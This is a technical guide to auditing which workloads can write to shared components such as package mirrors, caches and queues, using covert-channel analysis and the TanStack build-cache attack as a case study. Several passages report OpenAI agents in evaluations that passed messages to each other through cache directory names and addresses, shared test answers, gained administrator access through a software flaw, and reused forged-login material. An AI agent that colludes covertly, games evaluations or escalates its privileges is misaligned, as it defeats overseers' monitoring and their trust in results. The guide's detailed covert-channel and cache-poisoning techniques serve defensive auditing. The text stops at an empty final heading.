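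Scanning files for dangerous contents helps only if someone acts on the result. When Wiz tested Hugging Face, the platform was scanning pickle files and labelling suspicious ones, but it would still run a model it had labelled as dangerous because so many of its users relied on the format. Wiz uploaded a model that opened a remote command line when it loaded, and used it to obtain secrets that could have given access to other customers' models.

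Datasets can also cause code to run. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the July attack to a malicious dataset that exploited the company's processing system through a loader that ran code supplied with the dataset and a configuration field that the system processed as a template. Hugging Face has closed both paths.

Even a file that runs no code can make the program that reads it do something harmful. OpenAI describes an earlier step in the same attack that used HDF5, a format for large arrays of numbers. An HDF5 file can refer to data kept in another file. An agent uploaded one that pointed to the Hugging Face server's own settings, and the server opened it and returned those settings, including its credentials. The inventory should therefore record what programs do with each kind of entry they read, because the labels "data" and "code" are not enough to describe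 the risk.

### Queues, agent memory and logs

A job queue accepts descriptions of jobs, holds them until a machine is free to run them, and often accepts the results too. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* (2024) describes a queue at Replicate, a company that runs models for its customers. Many customers shared the queue, which required a login that Wiz's container did not have. But the container shared a network connection with a neighbouring one that had already logged in, and Wiz was able to send commands over that connection.

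The queue allowed additions but no edits. Wiz was still able to change a request by removing it, replacing the address to which Replicate would send updates, and adding it back. Wiz's server then received the customer's input and the model's output, and could change the output. The customer was another account belonging to Wiz. Replicate fixed the problem in 2024, but *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) described reaching the queue again by another route.

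A vector store holds passages of text along with lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so that a program can find the passages most relevant to a question. Agent memory consists of notes that an agent keeps from one task to the next, and it may be a vector store, a database or just a folder of text files. When an agent retrieves text from either one, that text becomes part of its language model's input. The model may follow instructions in the text, so a plain sentence can have an effect similar to code. Some writers are easy to miss. For example, if a nightly job copies a public forum into a vector store, anyone who can post in the forum can write to the store.

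Log and metrics stores accept whatever programs print, along with error messages, measurements and their labels. Almost every workload writes to these stores, and many people may be able to read them. In the Azure test, Orca Security had its replacement script print a secret, which the test user then read in the job's log. At SAP, Wiz requested the log server's configuration and received the keys to the bucket that held the logs, which included output from customers' jobs.

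An inventory entry that relies on a recent fix needs a fresh test, because the fix may be incomplete. Wiz reported its findings on 25 January 2024, and SAP fixed the first of them on 16 February. Twelve days later, Wiz bypassed that fix using two new vulnerabilities. SAP had fixed everything by 15 May.

Most of these findings come from companies that sell cloud security, which publish the cases where isolation failed, so the findings don't show how common the problem is across the industry. But the providers changed their services in response, which is good evidence that the writes were possible. Wiz reported that nobody had compromised customer data at SAP or Replicate.

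### Side-effect writes

A list of permitted uploads won't include side-effect writes, so the auditor has to look for them separately. One way is to perform each operation available to a workload once and compare the component's state before and after. The operations should include failures, such as a request for a package that doesn't exist or a login with the wrong password, because many systems record those too.

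A cache often stores the address of a request along with the answer, and the workload sets that address. Wijk and colleagues found that the small board OpenAI's agents used before the main one in July was made up of such addresses. One page name the agents invented, part of a discussion about how to work out the answers to their tasks, contained the words "WE-ALL-SEEK-CATFLAG-SEED-ORACLE".

Index pages can show the same kind of message to more readers. OpenAI gives a made-up example of behaviour it saw in training, in which agents put messages into web addresses that a shared index page then listed. One address, once decoded, ends with "agent-07: answer(Q12)=42; need answer(Q19)=?", so an agent that opens the index finds an answer to question 12 and a request for the answer to question 19.

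Directory names worked in much the same way on the main July board. The agents' usual tool for reading the cache listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, and Wijk and colleagues believe this is why messages began with "zz", which put them at the top. When recording a component that can list its contents, the auditor should note the listing order and any limit on the number of entries shown, since these affect what a reader sees first.

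Counters, such as Artifactory's download statistics, hold less data but are easy to miss. A workload can pass on the number 42 by downloading a package 42 times. Queue lengths, disk usage and the number of failed logins can also carry data, although other activity will add noise.

Error logs can contain text from a workload that has no access to the log store. Suppose a job requests a package called "key-is-in-folder-nine" from a package mirror. The mirror can't find it and writes an error message that includes the name. Anyone who can search the mirror's logs can read the name. The inventory should list the job as a writer to the log store, even though the mirror made the entry.

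Side-effect writes can also outnumber normal ones. Wijk and colleagues estimated from a sample that, even excluding messages, fewer than 5% of the July cache entries came from legitimate use of Artifactory. Most of the non-message entries appeared to be left over from attempts to reach web pages about the evaluations or to move data through the server.

A later workload can use such leftovers. Agents in the earlier attack had left material for forging administrator logins in parts of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found this material and used it to regain administrator access, so no hidden program had to keep running on the server in the meantime.

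### The inventory record

A hypothetical team trains a coding model and publishes an open-source library. It runs three kinds of workload. Sandboxed agents run code the model has written, with no internet access. Builds of outside contributions compile and test changes that strangers propose to the library. Release and training jobs train the model and build the packages that customers install. The team has little reason to trust the agents or the outside contributions, but it relies heavily on the release and training jobs.

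The record for this team's package mirror might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component and exact location | Package mirror, cache of the public Python repository |
| Owner | Platform engineer |
| Purpose | Supplies packages to workloads without internet access |
| Workloads that can change it | All three kinds |
| Credential | One shared read-only login; creating a directory needs no login |
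| Intended writes | None; the server refused a test upload |
| Side-effect writes | Package copies, "not found" answers, download counts, directory names |
| What readers do with entries | Install packages and run their code |
| How long entries last | Package copies indefinitely; "not found" answers for 30 minutes; directories unknown |
| Evidence | Access policy, recorded traffic, test writes from each workload on 1 December 2026 |
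| Readers | Not yet tested |
| Reviewer | Not yet tested |

The location has to be exact because two repositories on one server can have different rules. Recording the evidence and its date lets a later auditor distinguish what a colleague tested from what they read in a policy. The last two fields stay open because an inventory of writes doesn't establish who can see the writes or who examines them.

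The team's asset register listed five components: the build cache, container registry, training volume, checkpoint bucket and experiment tracker. Starting from the workloads added the package mirror, job queue and log store, all of which the platform engineer had set up for everyone's use. The full inventory covers eight components:

| Component | Sandboxed agents | Builds of outside contributions | Release and training jobs | What readers do with entries |
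|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Side effects: package copies, directory names | Side effects: package copies, directory names | Side effects: package copies, directory names | Install and run them |
| Build cache | None found | Upload build outputs | Upload build outputs | Put them into finished programs |
| Container registry | None found | Push images under any name | Push images under any name | Run them |
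| Training volume | Save transcripts; can write anywhere on the volume | None found | Save and edit training data | Train on them; load some with pickle |
| Checkpoint bucket | None found | None found | Save checkpoints | Load them with pickle |
| Experiment tracker | Set run names, notes and scores | None found | Save scores, notes and files | Compare runs and choose models |
| Job queue | None found | Side effect: the title of each contribution | Submit jobs | Start the jobs described |
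| Log store | Side effects: printed text, failed requests | Side effects: printed text, failed requests | Side effects: printed text, failed requests | Search them when something breaks |

Agents or outside contributions can write to seven of the eight components, all except the checkpoint bucket. The team had expected some of this, since the agents have to save their transcripts somewhere and the outside builds are faster with a cache.

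The test writes revealed two unexpected problems. According to the team's documentation, outside builds pushed only test images, but the team could also use the builds' credential to push a harmless image under a new name to the release area. The agents were supposed to save transcripts in one folder of the training volume, but the team could write a marked file from a sandbox to anywhere on the volume. Some training jobs load prepared data from that volume with pickle, so an agent that replaced one of those files could run code inside a training job.

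The reliability of the seven cells marked "none found" depends on how thoroughly the auditor looked. For the build cache, the agents had no credential, a scan from their sandbox found no route, and a test upload failed. For the job queue, the auditor found no credential or route but did not check whether the experiment tracker can start jobs when a score changes. The record should list this as an open question, because if the tracker can start jobs, the agents may be able to write to the queue through it.

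## Working out who can write and who can read

The team's record for its package mirror lists every workload that can change the mirror, but the field for readers is still blank. A list of logins isn't enough to complete it, because a workload that isn't allowed to open a file can sometimes still see the file's name or notice that the disk has filled up. Which workloads can observe a write depends on which part of the mirror it changed, so the auditor has to go through the mirror's operations one by one.

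Kemmerer's shared resource matrix gives the auditor an orderly way to work out who can write to a component and who can read from it. He designed it to find covert channels in operating systems, but it works for any component that several workloads share.

### Filling in the matrix

Kemmerer defines a shared resource as anything that more than one process can refer to or modify. He divides each resource into attributes, because two processes may be able to observe different properties of it. For example, one may be able to tell only whether a file is locked, and another only how big it is. He then makes a table with a row for each attribute and a column for each operation that processes can perform.

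Each cell can hold an M, an R, or both. M means that the operation can modify the attribute. R stands for "reference" and means that the operation reveals the attribute to its caller or checks it to decide what to do. When Kemmerer works from a description in English, he looks for words that usually indicate one or the other: "if", "checks" and "copy from" for R, and "set", "replace" and "copy to" for M.

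Suppose the team's mirror has six operations, which work as follows:

- **Download** returns a file. If the mirror has no copy, it fetches the file from the public repository, passes it on, and keeps a copy if the disk has room. Each download adds one to the file's download count.
- **Upload** stores a file under any unused name, if the disk has room. The new file's count starts at zero.
- **Create directory** makes an empty directory under any unused name. It takes up no disk space.
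- **List** shows the names of the files and directories in the cache.
- **Delete** removes a file or directory, and returns an error if nothing has that name.
- **Search** finds files by name and shows their download counts.

With six attributes as rows, the matrix has 36 cells:

| Attribute | Download | Upload | Create directory | List | Delete | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File contents | R, M | M | – | – | M | – |
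| File name | M | M | – | R | M | R |
| Directory name | – | – | M | R | M | – |
| Existence of an entry | R, M | R, M | R, M | R | R, M | R |
| Download count | M | M | – | – | M | R |
| Free space | R, M | R, M | – | – | M | – |

"Create directory" gets an R for existence because the mirror refuses a name already in use, so the caller learns that somebody has used it. Young, in *Detecting Covert Channels*, marks an R only where the caller learns something from the operation. Kemmerer's wider rule also puts an R for "download" and free space, although the caller gets the package whether or not the mirror has room for a copy. The wider rule is safer because other operations may reveal what one operation only checks.

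### Indirect reading

Kemmerer gives the example of a login operation that reads the password file and then updates a record of active users. A second operation reads only that record. But the record may depend on the passwords, so the analyst has to check whether the second operation reveals any of them.

To find such cases, Kemmerer computes what he calls the transitive closure of the matrix:

1. Take an operation that has an R in some row.
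2. Look along that row for another operation that has an M.
3. Wherever the other operation has an R, give the first operation an R too.
4. Repeat until no new Rs appear.

In the team's matrix, list has an R for file names. Download has an M for file names and an R for free space, so list also gets an R for free space. A workload can actually read free space indirectly in this way. When the disk is full, the mirror passes on a new package without keeping a copy, so a workload that downloads a new package and can't find it in the listing learns that the disk is full.

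The finished closure puts an R in every cell of the file contents and free space rows, and changes nothing else. Some of the new Rs are false alarms. For example, the only reason list gets an R for file contents is that download both reads contents and adds names, but the text inside a file doesn't affect which names appear. Kemmerer expects this and has the analyst check each indirect R by hand.

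Gligor says analysts can skip the closure if they can see a system only from outside, because it then adds no information about the system's inner workings. The closure is still worth doing for a mirror, because it takes only a few minutes and the free-space case came entirely from behaviour a user could observe.

### Blocking uploads

An attribute can carry information between workloads only if its row has both an M and an R. Five of the ten attributes in Kemmerer's example, a small file system, meet this condition, as do all six in the team's matrix.

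The cache was still writable, although the platform engineer had thought it was read-only because the mirror had rejected the team's test upload. Crossing out the upload column removes none of the six rows, because download can still change every attribute except directory names, and "create directory" changes those. Blocking deletions as well doesn't change the result. Without uploads, a writer can no longer choose a file's contents or store a file under an invented name, but it can still choose which packages appear, how often it downloads them, and what to call a directory.

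Kemmerer found a channel of the same kind in which the sender may read a file but not write to it. When the sender opens the file to read it, the system adds the sender to its list of processes using the file. The receiver, which may write to the file but not read it, tries to lock it. The lock succeeds only if no process has the file open, so the sender can send a 1 by opening the file and a 0 by leaving it closed.

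An auditor who sees "read-only" in a package mirror's policy therefore still has to look for an M under each operation the login permits.

### From a row to a channel

Having both letters in a row is necessary for a storage channel but not sufficient. The two workloads must also meet Kemmerer's four minimum conditions, as jobs A and B did with their downloads. Two sandboxed agents using directory names meet the first three because both can reach the cache, one can create a directory, and the other can list it. The fourth condition is a way to start the communication and keep it in order, for which the sender can begin each name with a number.

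According to Kemmerer, checking the fourth condition takes imagination and insight into the system. The starting signal may travel over another, slower channel, so an auditor who can't think of a way to synchronise two workloads should hesitate before dismissing a row.

A timing channel also needs a shared attribute and a way to start and sequence the communication. Both parties must also have a clock or another time reference, and the sender must be able to affect how long the receiver takes to detect a change. The team's mirror allows a timing channel too. A package that the mirror already holds arrives sooner than one it has to fetch, so a workload can time a download to learn whether another workload has requested the same package. This would work even if the team turned off list and search.

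The matrix is less useful for timing channels. Young considers it unsuitable for them. Gligor thinks it applies to them in principle but offers no specific help in finding them. Kemmerer found one in his example, but only after adding a clock and an operation that lets a process give up the processor early.

### Discarding harmless rows

Kemmerer's analysis of each remaining attribute ends in one of four conclusions. Gligor's guide, which the US National Computer Security Center published as NCSC-TG-030, repeats them as labels:

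- **L**, legal: the two workloads already have an approved way to communicate, so this one doesn't matter.
- **N**, no useful information: the receiver can't learn anything from the attribute.
- **S**, same process: the sender and receiver are the same.
- **P**, potential: the attribute may provide an unintended channel.

The guide also swaps the axes, with operations as rows and attributes as columns, so anyone who follows it has to look for columns with both letters.

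Each label concerns a particular sender and receiver, but the matrix lists only operations, so the auditor has to find out which workloads can perform each operation. The team created a marked directory from a sandbox and ran a listing and a search from each of its three kinds of workload. Every listing showed the directory, and every search worked. The team can now fill in the readers field in the mirror's record with "all three kinds, by listing and searching; tested 2 December 2026".

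The team also confirmed that its agents must not communicate with one another. With uploads and deletions refused, the labels for one agent sending to another are:

| Attribute | What the sender does | What the receiver does | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| File contents | Downloads a public package | Downloads the same package | N |
| File name | Downloads packages with agreed names | Lists or searches the cache | P |
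| Directory name | Creates a directory named after the message | Lists the cache | P |
| Existence of an entry | Downloads an agreed package, or doesn't | Searches for it | P |
| Download count | Downloads a package a chosen number of times | Searches for it and reads the count | P |
| Free space | Fills the disk, or doesn't | Downloads a new package, then checks whether the mirror kept it | P |

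The row for file contents can be removed because the receiver gets the same file whether or not the sender asked for it first. The other five rows stay. In Gligor's terms, the download count would be an event-count channel, in which the sender changes the status of a resource. Free space would be a resource-exhaustion channel, in which the sender uses the resource up. Both are noisy because other workloads also download packages and fill the disk. Directory names are by far the easiest to use because they can hold plain text.

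Two release jobs are allowed to read each other's files in the checkpoint bucket, so the auditor can reasonably label every row L for that pair. The agents also have an approved way to send text to the training jobs, because they save transcripts that those jobs train on. But if the team checks the transcripts before training and nobody checks the mirror, an agent could use the mirror to avoid the check. The label L is therefore safe only if the component in that row carries the same kind of material as the approved route, to the same reader, under at least the same checks.

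An S can also mislead. Kemmerer sees no channel where a process can sense only its own changes, which is sensible for a program that runs once. But the team's agents are meant to start each task afresh, so the auditor should treat each task as a separate process. Shared credentials cause a related mistake. If the mirror showed each login only its own download counts, the auditor might mark the row S, but all of the team's workloads use one login and would see one another's downloads.

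A P still doesn't prove that a channel works. Gligor distinguishes potential channels from real ones, for which somebody can describe a sequence of steps that works on the running system. Some potential channels depend on conditions that never occur. In Unix, for example, the read and write operations share an internal function, so if that function is analyzed alone, each operation appears to have some effects that only the other can have. The quickest way to find out whether a P on a package mirror marks a real channel is usually to try it, as the team did with the directory.

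### What a matrix built from manuals leaves out

Kemmerer claims only that his method increases confidence that the analyst has found every channel, "although it does not guarantee it". UC Davis' *Lecture 21* (2026) calls the method "comprehensive but incomplete", because the analyst must already know which resources workloads share and which operations affect them. The team's own matrix, for example, has no row for the "not found" answers that the mirror stores for 30 minutes, although the inventory record includes them. A second request for the same missing package gets a faster refusal, so these answers can also carry a signal.

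Gligor measured how much an analyst can miss by relying on documentation. The study compared two matrices showing which operations reference (R) or modify (M) the variables "mode", "lock" and "file table" in the file system of Secure Xenix, a version of Unix. One matrix was built from the reference manuals and the other from an automated analysis of the source code. The matrix from the manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for "mode" and about a third for "file table". For the operations it did include, more than half of the entries lacked an R or an M that the code analysis added.

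This evidence covers only one system and three variables, and Gligor helped to develop the tool that analysed the code. He acknowledges that a better manual would give a better result. But the errors were large, and all the ones he describes were omissions, which are the more dangerous kind of error in an audit. An auditor who leaves out an operation won't test it, and may then wrongly report that a workload can't write.

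JFrog has a rule against deploying artifacts to remote repositories. An auditor of a package mirror who relied on that rule might leave directory creation out of the audit table, even though the July message board at OpenAI was made by creating directories.

Manuals explain how to use a product. Gligor points out that they omit the details of how it works inside, so an analyst who has only manuals must guess or reason from similar systems known to have channels. Formal specifications are more detailed but also have gaps. Analysts who compared Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure computer of the 1980s, with its specification found that a significant amount of the code was not in the specification. This included code for performance monitoring, auditing and debugging, which the designers had considered irrelevant to the security policy. Variables in such code can still carry information. A mirror's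 download count is one such variable, since it exists only to provide statistics.

Similar products can also differ in the channels they have for passing information. In Unix, a program can't remove a directory that has files in it. If a program with low clearance is allowed to try to remove a directory used by a program with higher clearance, a refusal reveals that the higher-clearance program has put files there. Multics removed such directories along with their contents, so it didn't have this channel. So a matrix that another team made for a different mirror can suggest rows and columns, but its cells need checking again.

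Gligor recommends analysing the source code as well as the documentation. One method that examined the meaning of the code, and not just its form, took two programmer-years to apply to Secure Xenix by hand. Simpler automated tools produced many false alarms. In the SCOMP analysis, one left 68 suspicious flows, of which only 14 caused covert channels.

Few auditors will have the source code of a commercial mirror, or two years to read it. They can instead use the before-and-after comparison from the inventory, but its result may depend on the starting state. Gligor's example is the Unix operation for creating a file. If the file doesn't exist, the operation uses up one of a limited number of file slots. If it does exist, the operation empties it, which frees disk space. Similarly, an auditor who tests the download operation with a popular package will see a change only in the count, because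 the mirror already has a copy. The auditor also needs to run the test with a package that nobody has requested.

Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, recalls that analysts liked the matrix partly because they could use it with only a summary of a system's commands, though he adds that this was not recommended. A summary is still a good place to start. The auditor can fill in the cells from the manual on the first day, mark each one as untested, and then replace the marks with test results.

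### Noninterference

Unlike the matrix, noninterference analysis can prove that two workloads are isolated, at least for a precise model of the system. Goguen and Meseguer formulated the idea in 1982, and Gligor gives a version for two processes, X and Y.

Let *w* be any sequence of requests to the system that ends with a request from Y. Write Y(*w*) for the answer to that last request, and *w*/X for the same sequence with all of X's requests deleted. X does not interfere with Y if, for every such sequence,

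Y(*w*) = Y(*w*/X)

X does not interfere with Y if Y always gets the same answers as it would if X had never made a request. Suppose X downloads a rare package and Y then lists the cache. The package appears in the listing but would not have appeared without X's request, so this one sequence is enough to show that X interferes with Y.

If the equation holds for every sequence, nothing X does can affect Y's answers, no matter how long the delay or how many attributes the effect would have to pass through. This is a much stronger result than a matrix with no P in it, but it covers only the operations and answers in the model. UC Davis notes that timing channels are much harder to analyse this way, because the model would have to include the order of events.

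Nobody can check every sequence of requests, so Goguen and Meseguer proved an "unwinding theorem", which reduces the problem to checking single requests. Two states are equivalent for Y if any request from Y gets the same answer in both, and if making the same further request in both always leads to states that are also equivalent for Y. X does not interfere with Y if and only if every request from X leaves the system in a state that is equivalent, for Y, to the one before it.

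UC Davis uses a channel in Honeywell's Secure Ada Target, a computer design meant to keep levels of secrecy apart, to show what the analysis can find. A secret program either creates a secret object with an agreed name or does nothing. A less secret program, which can't see that object, tries to create one with the same name, writes a 1 to it and reads it back. The system never reports an error, but if the secret object exists, the creation fails and the program reads nothing. Otherwise, it reads the 1. The two starting states looked the same to the less secret program until a single request made them look different, so the proof fails and exposes the channel.

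Agents could do something similar on the team's mirror if the team disabled listing and searching. One agent would create a directory with an agreed name, and another would try to create the same directory and see whether the attempt failed. Hiding the error message might not prevent this, as the Honeywell case shows.

Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both noninterference and the simpler matrix method to the Secure Ada Target. According to UC Davis, they built the matrix by hand and found two channels, one through the secrecy level assigned to an object and one through its type.

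The stronger method takes far more work. Gligor explains that it requires a formal specification or possibly source code, that doing it by hand may be impractical for a large system, and that no automated tools could handle a large system in 1993. He also calls it "optimistic", because it tries to prove that interference doesn't occur. It suits a component built to isolate processes better than one with many shared variables. It is a poor choice for a package mirror, where the proof fails immediately because one workload's download is meant to speed up the next.

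Gligor lists avoiding false alarms as an advantage of noninterference. Millen replies, in effect, that false alarms still occur unless the analyst chooses the best description of what each process can see. That choice takes skill, so an inexperienced team shouldn't count on the advantage.

A team that will never attempt a proof can still use the definition as the basis for a test. The auditor records the answers to a reader's requests while the writer is idle, restores the component to its earlier state, lets the writer act, and repeats the requests. Any difference that the auditor can trace to the writer shows interference. If the answers match, the result covers only the requests tested.

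In *Timing Interference in Multi-Core RISC-V Systems*, Wrisley, Guanciale and colleagues tested a two-core processor in much this way, because they think documentation is rarely enough for a complete assessment. A read from one part of a shared memory cache took about 30 clock cycles when the second core was idle and about 42 when the second core was using the same part. The first core's private cache showed no change. They then used this timing difference to send data from one core to the other.

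### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

Many software teams already use a quicker method that Microsoft developed. The team draws a diagram of its system, with processes, data stores and the flows between them, and then asks a fixed set of questions about each element. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, show how to use it to find design flaws. The questions come from six categories of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) defines them roughly as follows:

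| Threat | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone or something else |
| Tampering | Changing something without authorisation |
| Repudiation | Denying responsibility for an action |
| Information disclosure | Viewing something without authorisation |
| Denial of service | Making a service worse or unavailable |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining abilities one should not have |

Not every STRIDE threat applies to every element. A data store is subject to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, plus repudiation if it holds logs. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What Does STRIDE Have to Do with Threat Modeling* excludes elevation of privilege, on the grounds that a data store only holds data.

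Asking these questions about the team's mirror would catch a repository that accepts uploads from anyone, a private package that outside builds can read, or a disk that one job can fill. It would also force the team to decide who should have access. In an example from MSDN Magazine (2009), asking the same questions about a database revealed that nobody had specified who could connect to it.

In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack describes the method as practical and usable by non-experts, and reports that Microsoft's threat-modelling methods have been effective at finding flaws in product designs. He worked there, but the claim about ease of use is plausible because a team could go through all eight components in its inventory in an afternoon, while making a matrix for each would take much longer.

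STRIDE is weaker on writes that the system permits. Microsoft defines tampering as an unauthorised change, but agents are authorised to create directories on the mirror. Its *Threat Modeling Tool Threats* describes tampering as "malicious modification of data", which doesn't fit well either, because the first OpenAI agent known to have left a note was asking for a file it needed. A careful team might still catch the problem under information disclosure, by asking whether one agent should see what another has written.

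But the diagram may keep the team from asking who can write to what. NoComplexity's *STRIDE Threat Model* allows similar elements to be merged if they are inside the same trust boundary, a line drawn around parts of the system that are trusted equally. Merging keeps diagrams readable, but when a thousand sandboxed agents become a single circle, the diagram can't show the messages they send each other. It is also likely to omit side-effect writes, because most people would draw a download as only an arrow from the mirror to the agent.

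A mirror is a running program with a data store behind it, and the diagram should show both. Drawing it only as a data store also leaves out the question about elevation of privilege, even though OpenAI's agents obtained administrator rights on Artifactory through a flaw in the software.

A team that already has STRIDE diagrams can correct most of this by drawing two agents wherever the design keeps agents apart and adding an arrow into the store for every operation that changes something there. The team needs the M entries from the matrix to place those arrows, so it makes sense to use STRIDE for a first pass over the whole inventory and then build a matrix for each component that workloads share across a boundary.

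## Tracing writes from less trusted to more trusted workloads

All three kinds of workload can read what any of them writes to the package mirror, but the team still has to find out what each does with the entries it reads. An untrusted workload that can write a file the release process later runs is a more urgent problem than two agents exchanging notes, because it doesn't require both sides to cooperate.

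For each component, the auditor compares the least trusted writer with the most privileged reader:

1. Rank the workloads by trust level, judging each by the least trusted code it runs.
2. Take the lowest-ranked workload that can write to the component, counting side-effect writes.
3. Take the reader with the most privileges, counting every credential its job holds.
4. Find out whether the reader runs the entries or relies on them for a decision, and whether anything checks them first.
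5. Flag the component if the writer can supply something that the reader will run or rely on.

This is Biba's rule against reading from less trusted sources, applied to one pair of workloads at a time. If the least trusted writer can change only something harmless to the workload that reads it, such as a download count, the auditor checks the next least trusted writer, which may be able to upload files.

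A job's trust ranking depends on the code it processes. A job that the maintainers wrote and run on their own account is still untrusted if it compiles a stranger's code.

### The team's build cache and container registry

Builds of outside contributions are the least trusted workloads that write to the team's build cache. The release job is the most privileged workload that reads from it, since it holds the credential for publishing packages to customers. To test whether a file could pass from one to the other, the team had an outside build store a harmless marked file as the output of one build step, under the hash that the official source code produces. The team then ran a trial release with publishing switched off, and the marked file ended up in the finished package.

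Outside builds are also the least trusted writers to the container registry. The release job runs inside an image that contains its compilers, and it pulls that image by tag. The team created a test tag in the release area and used the outside builds' credential to point it at a different image. The registry accepted the change, so an outside build could probably repoint the release job's tag too.

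| | Build cache | Container registry |
|---|---|---|
| Least trusted writer | Builds of outside contributions | Builds of outside contributions |
| What it can supply | An output stored under the official source's hash | An image under a name the release job uses |
| Most privileged reader | Release job | Release job |
| What the reader does | Puts the output into the package | Runs its whole build inside the image |
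| Check before use | None | None |
| Result | Flag | Flag |

The test also covers entries that nobody runs as code. For example, the sandboxed agents can set scores in the experiment tracker, and the team compares those scores to choose which model to release. The auditor should flag the tracker too, because a false score could change that choice.

A flagged reader is less trustworthy than its rank suggests, so the auditor should lower it to the rank of the writer that can control it and repeat the test until no ranks change. For example, the checkpoint bucket was the only component that neither the agents nor the outside builds could write to directly. But an agent can replace a pickle file on the training volume, and a training job that loads the file can write to the bucket. The auditor therefore has to flag the bucket on the second pass.

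### From a pull request to the release job

On 11 May 2026, an attacker used a path like the one through the team's build cache to compromise TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries. TanStack distributes them through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, and builds them with GitHub Actions. A GitHub Actions workflow is a set of jobs that starts in response to an event, such as a push of new code to the project's main branch.

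Anyone can propose a change to a public project by making a copy, called a fork, and opening a pull request. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attacker opened a pull request titled "WIP: simplify history build" at about 10:49 UTC. One of TanStack's workflows fetched and built the code from each proposed change to measure how it would affect the size of the finished files.

TanStack's main test workflow needed a maintainer to approve the run for this new contributor, and nobody did. The size workflow ran anyway because it used the `pull_request_target` trigger, which bypasses that approval. GitHub designed this trigger to run with the main repository's privileges. TanStack considers it fine for trusted operations such as adding labels, but the size workflow used it to run the contributor's untrusted code.

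At 11:11, the attacker added the malicious code to the pull request, and the size workflow ran it. At 11:29, the job saved a 1.1 GB entry to the repository's cache. Two minutes later, the attacker removed all changes from the pull request, closed it and deleted the branch, but the cache entry remained.

Almost eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer merged somebody else's harmless fix. This started the release workflow, which restored the poisoned entry. A second merge a minute later started another run, which also restored it. Between 19:20 and 19:26, the two runs published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two per package.

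The malware stole login details from any machine that installed it. It also published infected versions of other npm packages that the victim maintained. It spread to more than 170 packages, according to SLSA (2026), a project that publishes guidelines for protecting software builds. Each victim with publishing rights became another privileged reader of a component that the attacker could now write to.

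TanStack heard about the attack from an outside researcher at about 19:50. At 21:30, ten hours after the save, it deleted every cache entry in all its repositories.

### The cache's scope rule

TanStack's builds cached the packages they downloaded so that later jobs could reuse them. Each cache entry had a key made from the operating system's name and a hash of the lock file, which lists the exact version of every package the project needs. The project is public, so the attacker could work out which key the release workflow would use. The malicious code put its files in the folder of downloaded packages, and the caching step saved that folder under that key when the job ended.

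The key would not have helped the attacker if the size and release workflows had used separate caches. GitHub's *Dependency caching* explains that a run's access to caches depends on its branch or tag, "not on the identity of the workflow or job". Runs started by `pull_request_target` used the main branch's scope, as the release workflow did, whereas runs started by the ordinary `pull_request` trigger save to a separate scope.

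The main branch is also the worst place for a bad cache entry, because jobs on other branches can load it. When a job looks for a key, GitHub searches the job's own branch first and then the default branch, which is usually main.

The size workflow's author recognized part of the danger and wrote in a comment that the job running outside code should stay "untrusted with read-only permissions". But those permissions applied to the token that the job used to change the repository. The cache accepted a different token, internal to the machine running the job, which the permissions in the file did not affect. An auditor who read the file could have made the author's mistake of concluding that the job could not write anything.

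When TanStack published its postmortem on the day of the attack, it still needed to confirm from the job's logs whether the size workflow's setup step had called GitHub's caching tool. The cache entry's time, key and scope all fit TanStack's account, so the explanation is very likely right. Whatever the logs show, an auditor should count a job that runs code in the context of the default branch as a writer, even if its workflow file has no caching step. GitHub's documentation for CodeQL, its code-scanning tool, warns that such code can steal the cache's access token. The code can also fill the cache until GitHub removes legitimate entries, and then add poisoned ones.

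### Publishing without an npm token

Many projects publish to npm with a long-lived token, which a thief can copy and use from anywhere. TanStack used a safer method called trusted publishing. It had configured npm to accept packages from one workflow on its main branch. When that workflow ran, GitHub could issue the job a short-lived token proving its identity, which npm accepted in place of a stored secret.

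The malicious code was already running inside the workflow that npm trusted, so the attacker didn't need to steal an npm token. It took the short-lived identity token from the memory of the program running the job and sent packages directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran because the malware had broken the tests that had to pass first.

TanStack points out that once a project sets up trusted publishing, any code in the workflow can obtain a token that can publish. The most privileged reader of the cache was therefore the whole release job. A reviewer might have missed this because only the setup step used the cache, long before anything was published. An auditor should treat every step in a job as having all the privileges that the job can obtain.

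Checking the release workflow for unexpected edits would not have helped either, because the attacker did not modify it, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026).

Anyone who applied the trust test to TanStack's cache before May would have flagged it, because a stranger's pull request could supply files that the release job would run. Khan's *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024) had already described poisoning the cache of Angular, another JavaScript project, and proving that this gave access to the keys for deploying its website. TanStack acknowledges that it had not audited its `pull_request_target` workflows, even though developers had long known the pattern was dangerous.

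### Accurate records of a compromised build

The malicious packages carried valid provenance, a signed record of how a package was built, including the source repository, workflow and build service. A customer can check the signature and compare the details with what they expect.

In this case, the record correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and GitHub's build machines as the source of the packages. According to SLSA, even a customer who insisted on the expected builder would have accepted them. The record had no field to show that the job had restored files left by a stranger's pull request.

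Provenance still helps against an attacker who builds a fake package elsewhere, because that attacker can't produce a record naming the real repository. It doesn't help if untrusted code gets into the real build. An independent rebuild of the same source on separate machines would have been a better check, provided the build was reproducible (the same source always gives the same output). The rebuild would not have used the poisoned cache, so its output would have differed from the published package.

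Some reports described the records as meeting Level 3 of SLSA's build requirements. The SLSA project responded that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which requires authentic records but not builds that are isolated from one another. Khan had warned in 2024 that an attacker could use the cache to tamper with a Level 3 build and still get signed provenance. SLSA's position implies that a build open to this attack doesn't meet Level 3, even if it is labeled Level 3. An auditor who sees "Level 3" on a package therefore still has to find out which caches the build used.

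### What GitHub now blocks

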